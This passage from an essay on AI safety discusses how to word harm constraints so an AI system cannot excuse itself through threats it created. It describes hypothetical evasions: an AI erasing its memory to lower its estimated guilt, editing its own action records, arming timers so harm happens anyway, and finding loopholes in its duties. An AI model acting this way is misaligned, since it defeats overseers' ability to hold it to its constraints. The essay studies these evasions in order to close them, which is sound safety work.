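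A system starts work at 11.55 with no memory of the morning and finds an armed timer. The actual-cause rule works best in this case, because the system can apply it without knowing who installed the timer. Under the origin rule, the system could estimate the probability that it installed the timer itself. If that is 30 per cent, the expected harm of cutting the power is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. But a system that did install the timer could then reduce this figure from 1 to 0.3 by erasing its own memory.

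A safer rule is to presume that the system made any backup whose origin it cannot establish. That would sometimes deny a system the excuse when it had found the threat rather than created it, but little is lost here, because the system can leave the switch alone and warn somebody about the timer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly finds that constraints that take priority over everything else, such as "do not kill", are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, but can still be applied if other arrangements can move the system into a safe state.

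### A draft constraint

None of the four rules is adequate alone, but they can be combined. A draft might read:

1. Do not perform an act that you can foresee will be an actual cause of a listed harm, even if something else would have caused the harm anyway.
2. Do not create or strengthen a cause of a listed harm, unless it is part of a genuine safeguard against something worse.
3. If every option now open to you leads to a listed harm, choose the one that does the least damage from this point on.
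4. You may cite a danger in justification only so far as it would have existed without your choices and those of helpers you started.
5. If you cannot establish where a danger came from, treat it as your own.

At the cold store, the first clause forbids the cut and the second the timer. The third clause lets the system stop the flood, but the fourth prevents it from using the flood to excuse the damage. In the 60 per cent case, the first clause forbids the cut outright, and the 0.4 matters only if the system offers a justification or somebody has to decide how serious the breach was.

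Developers who guide their models in ordinary language could make a smaller change. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to consider its counterfactual impact, and an added phrase could exclude information that Claude or its helpers had made available. A careful reader might reach the same result without the phrase, because the constitution lists Claude's degree of responsibility for a harm as a separate factor.

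### What the rules cost

Tracing origins requires a record of what the system and its helpers did. Someone other than the system should also keep this record, because otherwise the system could edit it to make a backup cause it created look like one that already existed. Someone must also decide how far back the record goes. A system could evade a one-month record by setting a timer to cause the harm five weeks later, but a complete record may contain a lot of private information about people unconnected to the harm.

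A long record also makes the origin rule broader. A widely used AI system may have recommended the electrician who wired the cold store, drafted the grid operator's maintenance plan and helped the rival choose the site. If each of these counts as a choice that a threat descends from, hardly any threats still count as found, and the origin rule becomes almost as strict as the actual-cause rule. Requiring the system's contribution to be substantial would limit this, though people would disagree about what is substantial.

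The rules also need a causal model. Richens and colleagues assume for their main results that the model is known, and they discuss how to find an upper limit on the harm when it is not. Using the upper limit would be cautious, but it would lead the system to refuse some harmless acts. Even with the right model, looking for the smallest set of earlier acts that made the difference could mean checking 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, when there are 20 acts to consider. The origin rule needs only one recalculation after the tracing, because it removes all the marked items together. *Bounded Morality* adds that a system needs more constraints as it considers more people and things, and that these must hold over longer stretches of conduct as it plans further ahead. It also notes that rules can save a great deal of computing, because the system needn't evaluate the plans they exclude.

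### Do rule-based constraints make AI safer?

Barrington argues that absolute prohibitions are useful even for people who don't believe in absolute duties. Suppose an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people. It may have found a case where this is right, but its goals are far more likely to have gone wrong, so a prohibition will usually improve its behaviour. The argument also applies well to manufactured redundancy. When a system concludes that a destructive act is harmless because of a device it installed itself, a fault in its reasoning or goals is a much better explanation than a real exception.

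Barrington also accepts that a system will be motivated to find loopholes in its duties. A system banned from killing, for example, might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. He concludes that developers must specify the duties precisely and train systems properly to follow them. A but-for rule is not precise enough, because a system could evade it by arranging for the harm to happen anyway.

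Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to prefer rules about conduct. They distinguish objectives based only on outcomes from objectives based directly on actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed outcome-based objective will produce a catastrophe, because specifying a safe one would take an impractical amount of information. The proof doesn't apply directly to a but-for rule, which is not an objective. But a but-for rule has a similar weakness, because its verdict depends only on whether the harm depends on the act, and a capable agent can arrange for it not to. Under the actual-cause rule, how the harm came about matters. The proof doesn't show that such rules are safe, however, and Marklund and colleagues point out that judging only outcomes is what allows a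 system to find solutions, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody knows how to specify.

D'Alessandro is more sceptical, arguing that an AI could follow a respectable moral theory with strong duties against harm and still endanger humanity, and that nobody has found an uncontroversial way to make such a theory safe by adding absolute prohibitions. Much of his argument concerns extreme conclusions about whether people should have children, which have little to do with backups. But his points about risk thresholds and forced choices do apply, and the draft above leaves open where to set the threshold and which harms to list.

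In an online discussion of his argument, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI systems are prone to unpredictable "rules-lawyering", and added that how an agent acts on a rule depends on more than the rule's wording. A better-worded constraint removes the excuse of manufactured redundancy for a system that takes the constraint seriously and reasons from it. But the fourth clause of the draft gives a system that treats the constraint as an obstacle a reason to make the backups it created look like ones it found.
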